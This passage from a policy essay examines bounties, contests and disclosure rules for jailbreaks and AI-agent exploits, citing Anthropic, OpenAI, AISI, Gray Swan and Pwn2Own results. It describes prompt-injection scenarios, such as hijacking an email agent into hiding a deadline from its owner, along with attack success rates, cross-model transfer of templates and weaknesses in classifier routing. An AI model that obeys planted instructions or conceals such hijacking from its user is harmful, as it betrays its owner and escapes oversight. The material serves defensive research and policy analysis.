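The fullest results come from Anthropic's two contests on Constitutional Classifiers, which follow a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. In the first contest, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got all ten answered. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for about a week. After roughly 3,700 hours of attempts, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

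| Programme | Test and top reward | Participants and effort | Universal jailbreaks found | What the company fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifier contest, reported in early 2025 | Ten questions; $15,000 | 183 people; over 3,000 hours | None | Reduced refusals of harmless requests |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Eight levels; $55,000 paid in total | 339 people; about 3,700 hours | One | Launched upgraded classifiers in May 2025 |
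| Anthropic's biology bounty, since May 2025 | Eight questions; up to $45,000 by February 2026 | Over 100 active testers a month | A limited number, counting other outside tests | All but the most recent by February 2026 |
| Anthropic's cyber programme, since July 2026 | Suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; no reward announced | No figure | None known at launch | No figure |
| OpenAI's bounties on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Ten questions; $25,000 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
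| OpenAI's biology bounty, 2026 | Five questions for GPT-5.5; reward raised from $25,000 to $50,000 in July; only GPT-5.6 in scope after 27 July | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| 0DIN | Any model; reward depends on severity | "Tens of thousands" of researchers | Doesn't separate them from narrow ones | No figure |

The two contests are consistent with equally strong classifiers, even though the first looks like a success and the second like a failure. If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, a contest that found nothing in 3,000 hours would show with 95% confidence only that testers find fewer than one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours (3 ÷ 3,000). The second contest's rate of one in 3,700 hours is well within that limit. Testers' hours are also very unequal, since one expert may achieve more in an afternoon than a hundred beginners in a week.

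The rewards are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's top payment was $15,000 in 2024, and the company raised it to $25,000 in 2025 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. By Schechter's reasoning, an unclaimed reward would be a lower bound on the cost of breaking a system, but the tasks changed along with the payments. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for ten answers and $10,000 to the first team to get them with several prompts. By April 2026, OpenAI required only five answers for the same $25,000. It then doubled the reward, but this doesn't show that nobody had claimed it.

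A bounty also tests only the system that testers can reach. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a serious gap that no bounty hunter could have found by attacking the public model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply the classifiers that block dangerous biology to any traffic from the contractors who gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 contractors had access without the classifiers, and they exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. But for most of a year, it was offering large rewards for a way past its classifiers while these contractors could use its models without them.

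### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release, has measured how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a technique that was already public to the earlier model. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new technique. Both jailbreaks got the models to answer harmful questions about biology, and they worked about equally well.

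AISI compared only two models, chosen to illustrate progress, in one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI says the same model might take five hours to jailbreak on biology but only ten minutes on another subject. He also says that among the latest models from different companies, some took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A different pair of models could therefore have shown a few-fold improvement, or none.

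Later results mostly concern hacking:

| Model | Subject | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier leading model, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Leading model released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round of tests |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking | None found in thousands of hours by several teams |

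The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that it tried to block each jailbreak AISI reported, and that AISI expects to find similar ones. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, so the "jailbreak tax" that Nikolić and colleagues measured offers little protection against them.

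Fable 5 is the exception. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, AISI, the US government, private firms and the company's own teams had together tested its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That total can't be compared with AISI's six or seven hours, because it includes the time of all testers, even those who might never have succeeded. But AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its trends report, so its failure to find one in Fable 5 before the launch is good evidence that safeguards have improved.

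A criminal would probably need longer than AISI to find a jailbreak. OpenAI showed AISI its exact policy wording, the reasoning of the AI system that checks answers, and instant feedback on what its classifiers had flagged. Anthropic gave government testers its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. But criminals can keep trying for months, and once one of them succeeds, others can buy the result.

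### What made models harder to jailbreak

AISI credits the progress in biology to better safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Bounties contribute only to the search for jailbreaks, which AISI and the companies' staff also carry out. A more capable model doesn't seem to be automatically more robust. In data from a contest on attacking agents, AISI found almost no correlation between capability and robustness.

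Nobody has measured how much each safeguard contributed, and the companies' choices make this hard to measure. Anthropic launched its upgraded biology classifiers and its biology bounty in the same month. If biology is now the hardest subject to jailbreak, the reason could be the classifiers, the bounty, or an effect that required both.

Fable 5 is more informative because Anthropic opened its cyber bounty only after the model had withstood pre-release tests, so the bounty can't explain that result. In the month before release, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It also let the classifiers block many more harmless requests than before. Earlier bounties may have taught those researchers a good deal about classifiers, but the extra staff and stricter classifiers look like the more direct causes.

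Computers can also do much of the searching for jailbreaks. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, the model scored 83.0% on a set of hacking tasks when using the best jailbreak found, compared with 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, an attacker using that jailbreak could at first complete 10% of the tasks, and none after further fixes. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the search would have cost about $1 million, or as much as 21 of OpenAI's top bounties. OpenAI also gave four private testing firms over a month with the model and fixed everything they found before launch, but AISI still broke the safeguards in every round.

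AISI's success after all this work suggests that many jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 remained to be found, as Rescorla feared would be true of software flaws. Anthropic is more hopeful about its biology classifiers. It says many of the jailbreaks it knows of exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also block others that are still undiscovered. If so, paying for a single jailbreak can prevent several. The two companies may both be right, since safeguards against hacking must allow a lot of legitimate security work that looks similar.

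The best evidence for bounties is that Anthropic, as far as it could tell, heard about universal jailbreaks before criminals did, as should happen if payment speeds up defence. Between May 2025 and February 2026, it learned of universal jailbreaks from its bounty and from outside testers, but knew of none that was public. It had predicted that highly effective public ones would be available on as many as one day in five. The firms it pays to search criminal forums also found none for sale.

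Anthropic admits that its searchers may have failed to get into the right forums. It had also cut back a form of monitoring that could have revealed jailbreaks in actual use, because it hadn't found the results useful enough. A skilled attacker who kept quiet could therefore have escaped notice. The company also took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported.

Anthropic may eventually rely less on outsiders. The newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's goal of having an internal team that finds potential jailbreaks better than all its bounty participants combined. This is still a goal, which suggests that outsiders are finding jailbreaks the staff miss. Classifiers and the people who build them probably account for most of the improvement, and bounties have helped mainly by showing those people which weaknesses to work on.

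### Publishing for nothing

Some of the best-known jailbreakers publish their techniques instead of selling or reporting them. The most prominent, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, published an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of the model's release. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, took this as proof that people had already got round the model's restrictions on cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor and gave nobody access to the dangerous abilities it was trying to block.

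Because the method was public, other experts could examine it and decide who was right. Under a confidentiality agreement, outsiders have to trust the company's account of how serious a finding was. Publication also warns every AI company at once and gives the affected one a strong reason to hurry, since Anthropic considers whether a jailbreak is public when deciding how to respond.

Publishing a jailbreak lets criminals use it until the company blocks it. The formula from the earlier worked example gives a rough comparison with confidential reporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company fixes a published jailbreak in a week but takes two months to fix one reported confidentially. Publication gives attackers seven days of use. A confidential report gives them an average of 22 days if they find a given jailbreak independently at a rate of 0.5 a month, and three days if the rate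 is 0.05.

Slow fixes can therefore cancel the advantage of secrecy if attackers are likely to find the same jailbreak soon. But this calculation includes only the number of days, not the number of attackers. A published prompt may reach thousands of people, whereas a criminal who finds it alone may not share it, so publication would have to save a great deal of time to make up for the extra attackers. A disclosure deadline like those used for software flaws would probably work better, because it keeps pressure on the company without giving criminals the first chance to use the jailbreak. A permanent confidentiality agreement rules out such a deadline.

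In July 2026, Pliny announced that he was withholding a universal jailbreak technique. He normally publishes his techniques, so this suggests that even a committed advocate of openness sees some jailbreaks as too dangerous to release. Claims about secret techniques are easy to make. Pliny's record of producing jailbreaks makes his more believable than a forum seller's, but readers still can't judge how many tasks the technique unblocks or how well the model performs them.

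Withholding a jailbreak protects the public only until someone else finds it. Developers can't fix a jailbreak they don't know about, and announcing the discovery alerts other searchers that there is something to find. A confidential report would keep the technique from criminals just as well and let the company block it. Someone who objects to bounty terms can still report a jailbreak without joining a programme. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an address to which any user may send jailbreaks.

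### Objections to paid programmes

Critics say the rewards are too low, and for an average participant they clearly are. If finding one universal jailbreak takes 3,700 collective hours, as in the February 2025 contest, a $45,000 reward comes to about $12 an hour. An expert who could do it in seven hours would earn more than $6,000 an hour. The programmes therefore suit a few very skilled people, and Anthropic's smaller payments for partial success are partly meant to keep everyone else taking part.

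Companies offering rewards also have to compete with criminal buyers. The $30 instructions that Group-IB found would rarely earn a seller as much as $45,000, but a group trying to build a biological weapon might pay far more for a technique that worked. Anthropic says its bounty may become less effective if universal jailbreaks are worth more than it pays. This is one reason it pays firms to look for black markets.

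A bounty can disrupt a black market even when it pays less than the market does, because any buyer could report the jailbreak and claim the reward. If each buyer has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody has reported it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, after 20 sales and less than 1% after 100. Anthropic relies on this argument when it says that a seller would have to choose buyers carefully. The argument is weaker if buyers don't want to give the company their names, and it fails for wrappers, whose customers never see the prompt unless it leaks.

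The rewards also do little to address ordinary crime. The largest are for jailbreaks that unblock dangerous biology, while customers on criminal forums mostly want malware, phishing emails and scams. Anthropic's cyber programme covers some of this but doesn't advertise a reward, and the classifiers it tests don't cover fraud. Focusing on biology is sensible if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but the companies' biggest bounties could work perfectly and still hardly affect the trade in $30 prompts.

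Secrecy also leaves other companies exposed when a jailbreak works on their models. If the confidentiality agreement covers the technique itself, the finder can't warn them. 0DIN avoids part of this problem by testing each technique on many models, but its catalogue, like Trenchant's exploits, would be worth stealing.

Testers outside a programme risk losing their accounts because their work looks much like an attack. OpenAI may ban users who repeatedly seek dangerous help, and it concedes that its automated systems will flag some valuable defensive work. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 deliberately block penetration testing and bug bounty work because the company can't yet tell honest professionals from criminals. Special accounts largely solve the problem for approved testers. They don't help talented amateurs who lack the affiliation or experience that OpenAI asks about, and who may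 find it easier to publish their findings anonymously or sell them. Testers also face separate legal risks, which depend on what each programme's rules promise.

Bounties could also train people who later sell jailbreaks to criminals. Someone who spends months attacking Anthropic's classifiers keeps the skills they learn, even if they sign a confidentiality agreement. A reward doesn't guarantee loyalty, as shown by the hacker who claimed to have collected software bounties from companies they had also extorted. Private programmes limit the danger by checking applicants and monitoring them. Public contests carry more of this risk because anyone can practise and get feedback for free. But people can already learn from published jailbreaks and practise on ordinary accounts, so a programme with a hundred or so regular testers probably creates few additional sellers.

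Finally, bounty organisers such as 0DIN have something to sell. A few days after Fable 5's suspension, Hall announced that 11 jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue had worked on the model on its first day. The same catalogue had produced 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. The announcement also advertised 0DIN's scanning product to companies worried about such attacks.

The fall from 130 to 11 is believable, partly because a company selling protection has little reason to praise Anthropic's progress, but it may exaggerate how much safer the model had become. The catalogue contains techniques that people had already discovered, and some of those people will have reported them to Anthropic or published them. A developer can block known techniques and remain vulnerable to new ones, so the count is a better measure of how well Anthropic learned from past jailbreaks than of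 how long an expert would need to jailbreak the model today.

The figure of 11 is also less alarming than the headline implies. Hall doesn't say what counted as a success, or whether any of the 11 unblocked more than one task. They could have been minor jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals without producing anything dangerous. Hall calls 11 a minimum because the suspension cut testing short, but if 0DIN had already tried its whole catalogue, more time would have added only newly discovered techniques. Hall also blames Pliny's jailbreak for the suspension, but Anthropic attributes it to a report by Amazon's researchers. 0DIN could make its claim much more useful, without revealing the techniques, by publishing how many it tried on each model, how many tasks each one unblocked and how good the answers were.

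## Exploits against AI agents

An attacker who hijacks someone else's agent gains access to whatever the agent can use, such as its owner's email, source code or money. Free uncensored models limit the price of jailbreaks but not of agent exploits, because running such a model doesn't give an attacker access to another person's accounts.

Other ways of stealing limit what a thief will pay for an agent exploit. If a thief can buy an employee's stolen password, they have no reason to pay more for an exploit that reaches the same company files. Agent exploits should be worth most when many people use the same agent in similar ways, because one attack might then work against all of them.

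### Two kinds of weakness

Some agent exploits depend on flaws in the software around the model. Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor can run programs on their users' computers. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces weaknesses in all three to developer tools with too much power and misplaced trust between agents and users. The makers can treat these weaknesses much like other software flaws. Contestants at Pwn2Own, an annual hacking contest, found some of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*, makers have 90 days to release patches before the organiser publishes the details.

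No patch fully prevents prompt injection. A developer can train the model to ignore planted instructions, add a system that looks for them, or restrict what the agent may do. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful if it does. But a developer who blocks one reported attack can't be sure that a reworded version will fail.

Even a long run of failed attacks is weak evidence that an agent is secure. Willison discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts on one assistant failed, and he still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. By the calculation used earlier for Anthropic's first classifier contest, 6,000 failures show only, with 95% confidence, that similar attempts succeed less than once in 2,000 tries (3 ÷ 6,000). Sending 2,000 emails costs a criminal almost nothing, and a more skilled attacker might need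 far fewer.

### Contests to hijack agents

Gray Swan, a security start-up in Pittsburgh, runs the largest public contests of this kind. It launched the newest, IPI Black (short for indirect prompt injection), on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls it the largest and most realistic contest so far. IPI Black does have the largest prize fund of the three contests in the table, but Reflection, as a sponsor, is not a neutral judge of its realism.

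| Contest | Attempts | Successful attacks | Success rate | Models | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPI Black, from October 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | $300,000 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% | 13 | $40,000 |
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, March–April 2025 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 3.4% | 22 | $171,800 |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results for late 2025. Gray Swan organised the contest with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies. The 464 participants tried to hijack agents in 41 invented situations. In one, they had to make an assistant that was checking email mark an urgent deadline as read, so that its owner would miss it. In nearly all the situations, an attack counted only if the agent's final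 reply also gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. This makes the results more relevant to theft, because a victim who notices nothing won't complain to the agent's maker.

Some attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants got Gemini to fail in all 37 situations that counted towards the final results, and Opus to fail in 13 of them. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test, and it could easily have been due to chance.

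The contest was easier than real crime in one respect, since participants could read the agent's whole prior conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit. But a thief who buys an exploit is buying one that has already worked, so the average over all attempts, including beginners' failures, is the wrong measure of the thief's chances. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. A buyer who faced a similar set-up could therefore hope for a success rate closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

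Such a buyer might also be able to use the attack on other companies' agents. When the researchers reran 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 against every other model, the attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked only on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 situations and on nine models. Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gives the two government institutes all the attacks. OpenAI therefore doesn't receive the attacks on Claude, which are among the most likely to work on OpenAI's own models, though the institutes could warn it.

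For each model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that the supply was running out. The contest wasn't a fair test of whether paying for attacks uses them up, because the companies weren't fixing vulnerabilities during it and participants could reuse successful attacks. A better test would be whether attacks take longer to find from one round to the next.

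The overall success rate hardly changed between the two contests of 2025, but their rules differed too much for a comparison. The earlier contest covered 44 harmful behaviours (Gray Swan, 2025) and let participants attack agents by talking to them directly. In an example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a user persuades a medical agent to disclose another patient's records. The later contest allowed only planted instructions and usually required the agent to hide the attack. Gray Swan has held five more rounds in 2026, not counting IPI Black. If it published success rates for a fixed set of tasks in every round, it would provide some of the best evidence on whether agents are becoming safer.

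Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now able and willing to look for exploits in AI systems. In the company's first contest, in 2024, skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents require more technical knowledge. We would expect fewer people to take part if paid testers had already found the easy attacks and developers had fixed them. But Fredrikson also blames the work of setting up the test environments, which would deter people even if the models were no safer. He sells testing services, so he has some interest in describing the work as difficult.

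Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites its best performers to do real testing work. This could train future criminals as well as testers, but it also gives people a legal way to earn money from their skills, which bounties with a single large prize do less well.

### Turning attacks into defences

Gray Swan also uses attacks from its contests to train Shade, an automated attacker that AI companies use to test their models. A prize can therefore pay for more than one fix. HackerOne's model of the zero-day market suggested that rewarding tools for finding flaws was a more efficient use of money than rewarding individual flaws, and Shade is close to that kind of tool.

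In September 2026, Anthropic published results from two versions of Shade, the second of which had trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. Anthropic ran the tests with and without an extra safeguard that inspects what an agent reads before the agent acts on it.

| Model | Older attacker, without and with the safeguard | Stronger attacker, without and with the safeguard |
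|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%; 2.05% | 56.87%; 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%; 0.39% | 90.93%; 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%; 0.09% | 19.47%; 15.76% |

An attack's success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. The extra safeguard cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks, compared with 38 without the safeguard. The safeguard is therefore useful against someone who gets one try, but much less useful against someone who can keep trying unnoticed.

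Anthropic stresses that real attackers would rarely have so many attempts, or the chance to practise on the exact task. Anthropic got much better results for agents that use a web browser. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 situations with the strongest safeguards on. But testers had developed those attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would stop attackers who adapted to them.

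In the coding tests, a safeguard meant to stop users from misusing Fable 5.1 also appeared to make their agents easier for outsiders to hijack. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. They passed on about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, rather than the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the classifiers may have passed on the most dangerous attacks, leaving Fable 5.1 with an easier test. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

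Other companies' results fit the same pattern. Reflection tested a short instruction telling an agent to treat whatever it reads as data, not orders. On one set of tasks, this reduced the attack success rate against a model called Inkling from 43.4% to 1.1%, but every attack in the test used the same template. When Gray Swan ran Shade against Reflection's own model, Beam, individual injections rarely worked, but in most situations a persistent search could still find one that did.

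OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that instructions planted in outside material are harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of planted ones. OpenAI used different tests for the two, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't rely on training alone, and should restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted material from controlling their actions. These measures can also lower the value of exploits, including ones nobody has found or reported. For example, if an agent can't send money without its owner's approval, an exploit for it is worth less to a thief.

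### What defenders pay

The prices of patchable flaws are easiest to compare at Pwn2Own, a contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, because contestants attack both AI agents and ordinary software there. The contest added an AI category in 2025 and split it into four in 2026: databases for AI, coding agents, programs for running models locally, and Nvidia products (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*).

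| Target in 2026 | Sum on offer |
|---|---|
| Cursor, a coding agent | $30,000 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | $40,000 |
| LM Studio, a program for running models locally | $40,000 |
| The part of Apple's Safari browser that displays web pages | $75,000 |

These sums are the prizes offered, not those awarded, and come from the Zero Day Initiative's contest schedule, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). The prize for exploiting a leading coding agent was about half that for exploiting part of a major browser. The organiser sets the prizes in advance, so they reflect its priorities and its guess at the difficulty more than bidding between buyers. Browser makers have also had many years to remove the easy flaws. The coding-agent prizes are much further below prices in the broker market, where Operation Zero advertised millions of dollars for phone exploits.

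Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that contestants won $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days across all products, or about $27,600 per zero-day. The prizes in Gray Swan's contest of late 2025 work out at less than $5 per successful attack. This gap is a poor guide to how dangerous prompt injections are relative to software flaws, because Gray Swan collected thousands of attacks, many of them variations on one another, whereas the Pwn2Own total counts only distinct flaws. Gray Swan's low figure does show that companies can collect attacks cheaply when many people compete for a few prizes.

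AI may also be changing how quickly people find flaws in agents. Every team at Pwn2Own in 2026 used language models, according to Trend Micro. Criminals who use the same tools will probably find some of the same flaws. In 2025, contestants attacking Nvidia products were already finding flaws that somebody else had reported, which the contest calls "collisions".

Microsoft ran one of the earlier contests from December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) says participants attacked specific defences so that Microsoft and others could use the data to improve them. AI companies also pay for attacks on agents outside these contests. OpenAI opened a bounty for abuse of its agents on 25 March 2026, covering prompt injection and data theft. Digital Applied's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty* (2026) gives the top reward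 as $100,000, but another published figure is only $25,000. Ticong's *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional security flaws to nearly $172,000 in November. That is more than three times what OpenAI or Anthropic pays for a universal jailbreak in biology.

OpenAI's bounty only accepts attacks that work at least 50% of the time, according to Digital Applied. This rule makes reports easier to check and discourages people from submitting attacks that worked by luck, but it could also exclude dangerous ones. A criminal who can plant the same text in front of 10,000 agents would hijack 100 of them even if the attack worked only 1% of the time. Gray Swan's contests accept attacks that have worked only once, so they may catch some of those that OpenAI's bounty excludes.

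Security vendors have also begun offering prizes. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announces an online game with $100,000 in prizes, open to "anyone who can type". *This security company is offering $10,000* (Cawley, 2026) describes a smaller prize, for defeating a product that protects agents. Such prizes are partly advertising. If nobody claims the $10,000, the company can present this as proof that its product works, although an expert could earn several times as much at Pwn2Own.

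### Looking for criminal buyers

The Cambridge researchers found no practical discussion of attacking other people's AI systems on criminal forums up to the end of 2025. In January and February 2026, Check Point Research found forum members sharing a packaged jailbreak for Claude Code, with screenshots of malware it had supposedly produced. People use this package on their own agents to make them write malware. The same method might work against others if an attacker could get the package into their projects, but Check Point doesn't describe anyone offering an exploit for hijacking someone else's agent.

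This evidence is limited because it covers only two months of 2026 and careful sellers avoid forums that security companies watch. Brokers who supply governments may well want exploits for widely used agents, but they have little reason to advertise to criminals, and such sales would probably be private.

Criminals can also attack agents without buying an exploit. Nine of the resale services described earlier inserted malicious code into their customers' traffic. They did not need a prompt injection, because customers had already chosen to send their agents' instructions through these services. Malicious "skills" could work in a similar way. Skills are packages of instructions that strangers publish online and that many agents can load. A user who installs one may give it access to everything the agent can reach, so an attacker could give a skill away and make money from the data it stole.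 Malicious skills would therefore be evidence of crime against agents, but not necessarily of a trade in exploits.

One template worked in about half of Gray Swan's situations, so the difficulty of making a reusable attack can't fully explain the lack of visible sales. A likelier reason is that criminals still do well with stolen passwords and ordinary phishing, which they already know how to use. Arrow's paradox also applies, so if a criminal market forms, sellers will probably offer a service, as they do with wrappers.

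On the available evidence, defenders were paying for attacks on agents at least a year before criminals were visibly trading them. Criminals were already selling jailbreak wrappers in 2023, when many developers' bounty programmes excluded jailbreaks, so the order there was closer to the reverse. Contests and bounties probably did little to create the defenders' head start on agents, because agents with access to valuable accounts are fairly new and there is no sign that contest entrants would otherwise have sold their attacks to criminals.

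A forum advertisement for an exploit against a named agent would be a weak sign that this had changed, because many sellers of criminal AI exaggerate. Repeat customers, or a subscription that the seller updates after each fix, would be much stronger evidence. If a broker such as Operation Zero publicly offered a price for exploits against a popular coding agent, that would indicate demand from governments. AI companies could detect a market earlier than anyone else, because they can see much of what their agents read. If they found different offenders using the same attack text against unrelated victims, a common supplier would be a likely explanation. They could also check every attack they buy against their past records and publish how often criminals had already used the attacks.

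## Who should be told of a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak or an agent exploit can tell the company that makes the model, other companies whose models share the weakness, a government, or the public. The US government has written rules for deciding when to tell a software maker about a flaw, but there are no agreed rules for jailbreaks. In June 2026, news of a jailbreak reached the White House, and as a result nobody could use Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

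### How the US government decides about software flaws

Government agencies find and buy zero-days for spying, police work and military operations. But keeping a flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed, including the government's own citizens. Officials call these competing interests vulnerability equities, and the US weighs them through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

Schwartz and Knake had both worked on cybersecurity policy at the White House. Their 2016 paper, *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*, traces the process to a directive that President George W. Bush signed in 2008. Agencies adopted written rules in 2010 but followed them poorly until 2014. The public learned of the process that April, after Bloomberg News accused the National Security Agency (NSA) of secretly exploiting Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The NSA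 denied it.

The US government published a fuller charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. An agency must submit any flaw it learns of that is new and not publicly known. A board then decides what to do. Its members come from ten departments and agencies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, runs the board's secretariat.

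By default, the government tells the maker about a flaw. It may keep the flaw secret only if it has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Board members consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against the flaw's value to the government, and also consider the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If they decide to keep a flaw secret, they must review the decision every year.

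The main exception is when an agency has agreed with a seller or a foreign partner to keep a flaw secret. That agreement can prevent disclosure even if the board would have preferred to disclose the flaw.

### The arguments for telling and for keeping

Secret exploits can leak. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016) describes how a group called Shadow Brokers published 15 exploits in August 2016 that almost certainly came from the NSA. Several apparently used zero-days in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, which protect many American companies. Until the makers could write patches, anyone could use the exploits against those companies. Peter Williams's thefts from Trenchant later showed that private stockpiles carry the same risk.

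Schwartz and Knake favour disclosure but think the government should sometimes keep a flaw secret. For example, if the police are lawfully intercepting a suspect's messages through a zero-day and have no other source of information, reporting the flaw would end the investigation. They also argue that giving up zero-days entirely would amount to ending signals intelligence. This seems exaggerated, since spies can also use old flaws and stolen passwords.

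The government says it keeps few flaws secret and discloses about 91%, according to Hennessey (2016) in *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy*. The other 9% includes flaws that software makers patched themselves. But agencies have the most reason to keep the flaws that are most useful for breaking into computers, so even a small share could account for much of the danger.

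The 2017 charter adopted some of the reforms that Schwartz and Knake had proposed, such as public criteria and regular review. It did not adopt their proposals to move the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security and to stop agencies from signing secrecy agreements with people who sell them flaws. They also wanted sellers to give up the right to sell the same flaw to anyone else.

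Hennessey, a former NSA lawyer, opposed both because she thought Homeland Security was the least suitable agency for the close decisions and exclusive rights would make many tools too expensive. She is probably right about the cost, because a seller would charge more for giving up every other customer. But a government that buys without exclusive rights may be paying someone who also sells to its enemies.

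Hennessey also argued that disclosure helps only if someone then fixes the flaw, because otherwise the government loses a tool and the public gains nothing. She complained that people were demanding disclosure without asking what a company should have to do once told. The Fable 5 case later raised that question in an extreme form.

### Whether the process covers AI models

The charter doesn't mention AI models. It applies to "information systems and technologies", which is broad enough to include them, but it defines a vulnerability in terms of threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It also leaves out the misuse of features a device already has.

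An exploit that makes an agent send its owner's email to a stranger fits this definition easily, but a jailbreak doesn't. Someone who gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot may not touch anyone else's data, and an official could call the jailbreak a misuse of an ordinary feature. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., 2026) identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI, most of them fundamentally different from traditional software flaws, so rules written for software can't be relied on to classify them correctly.

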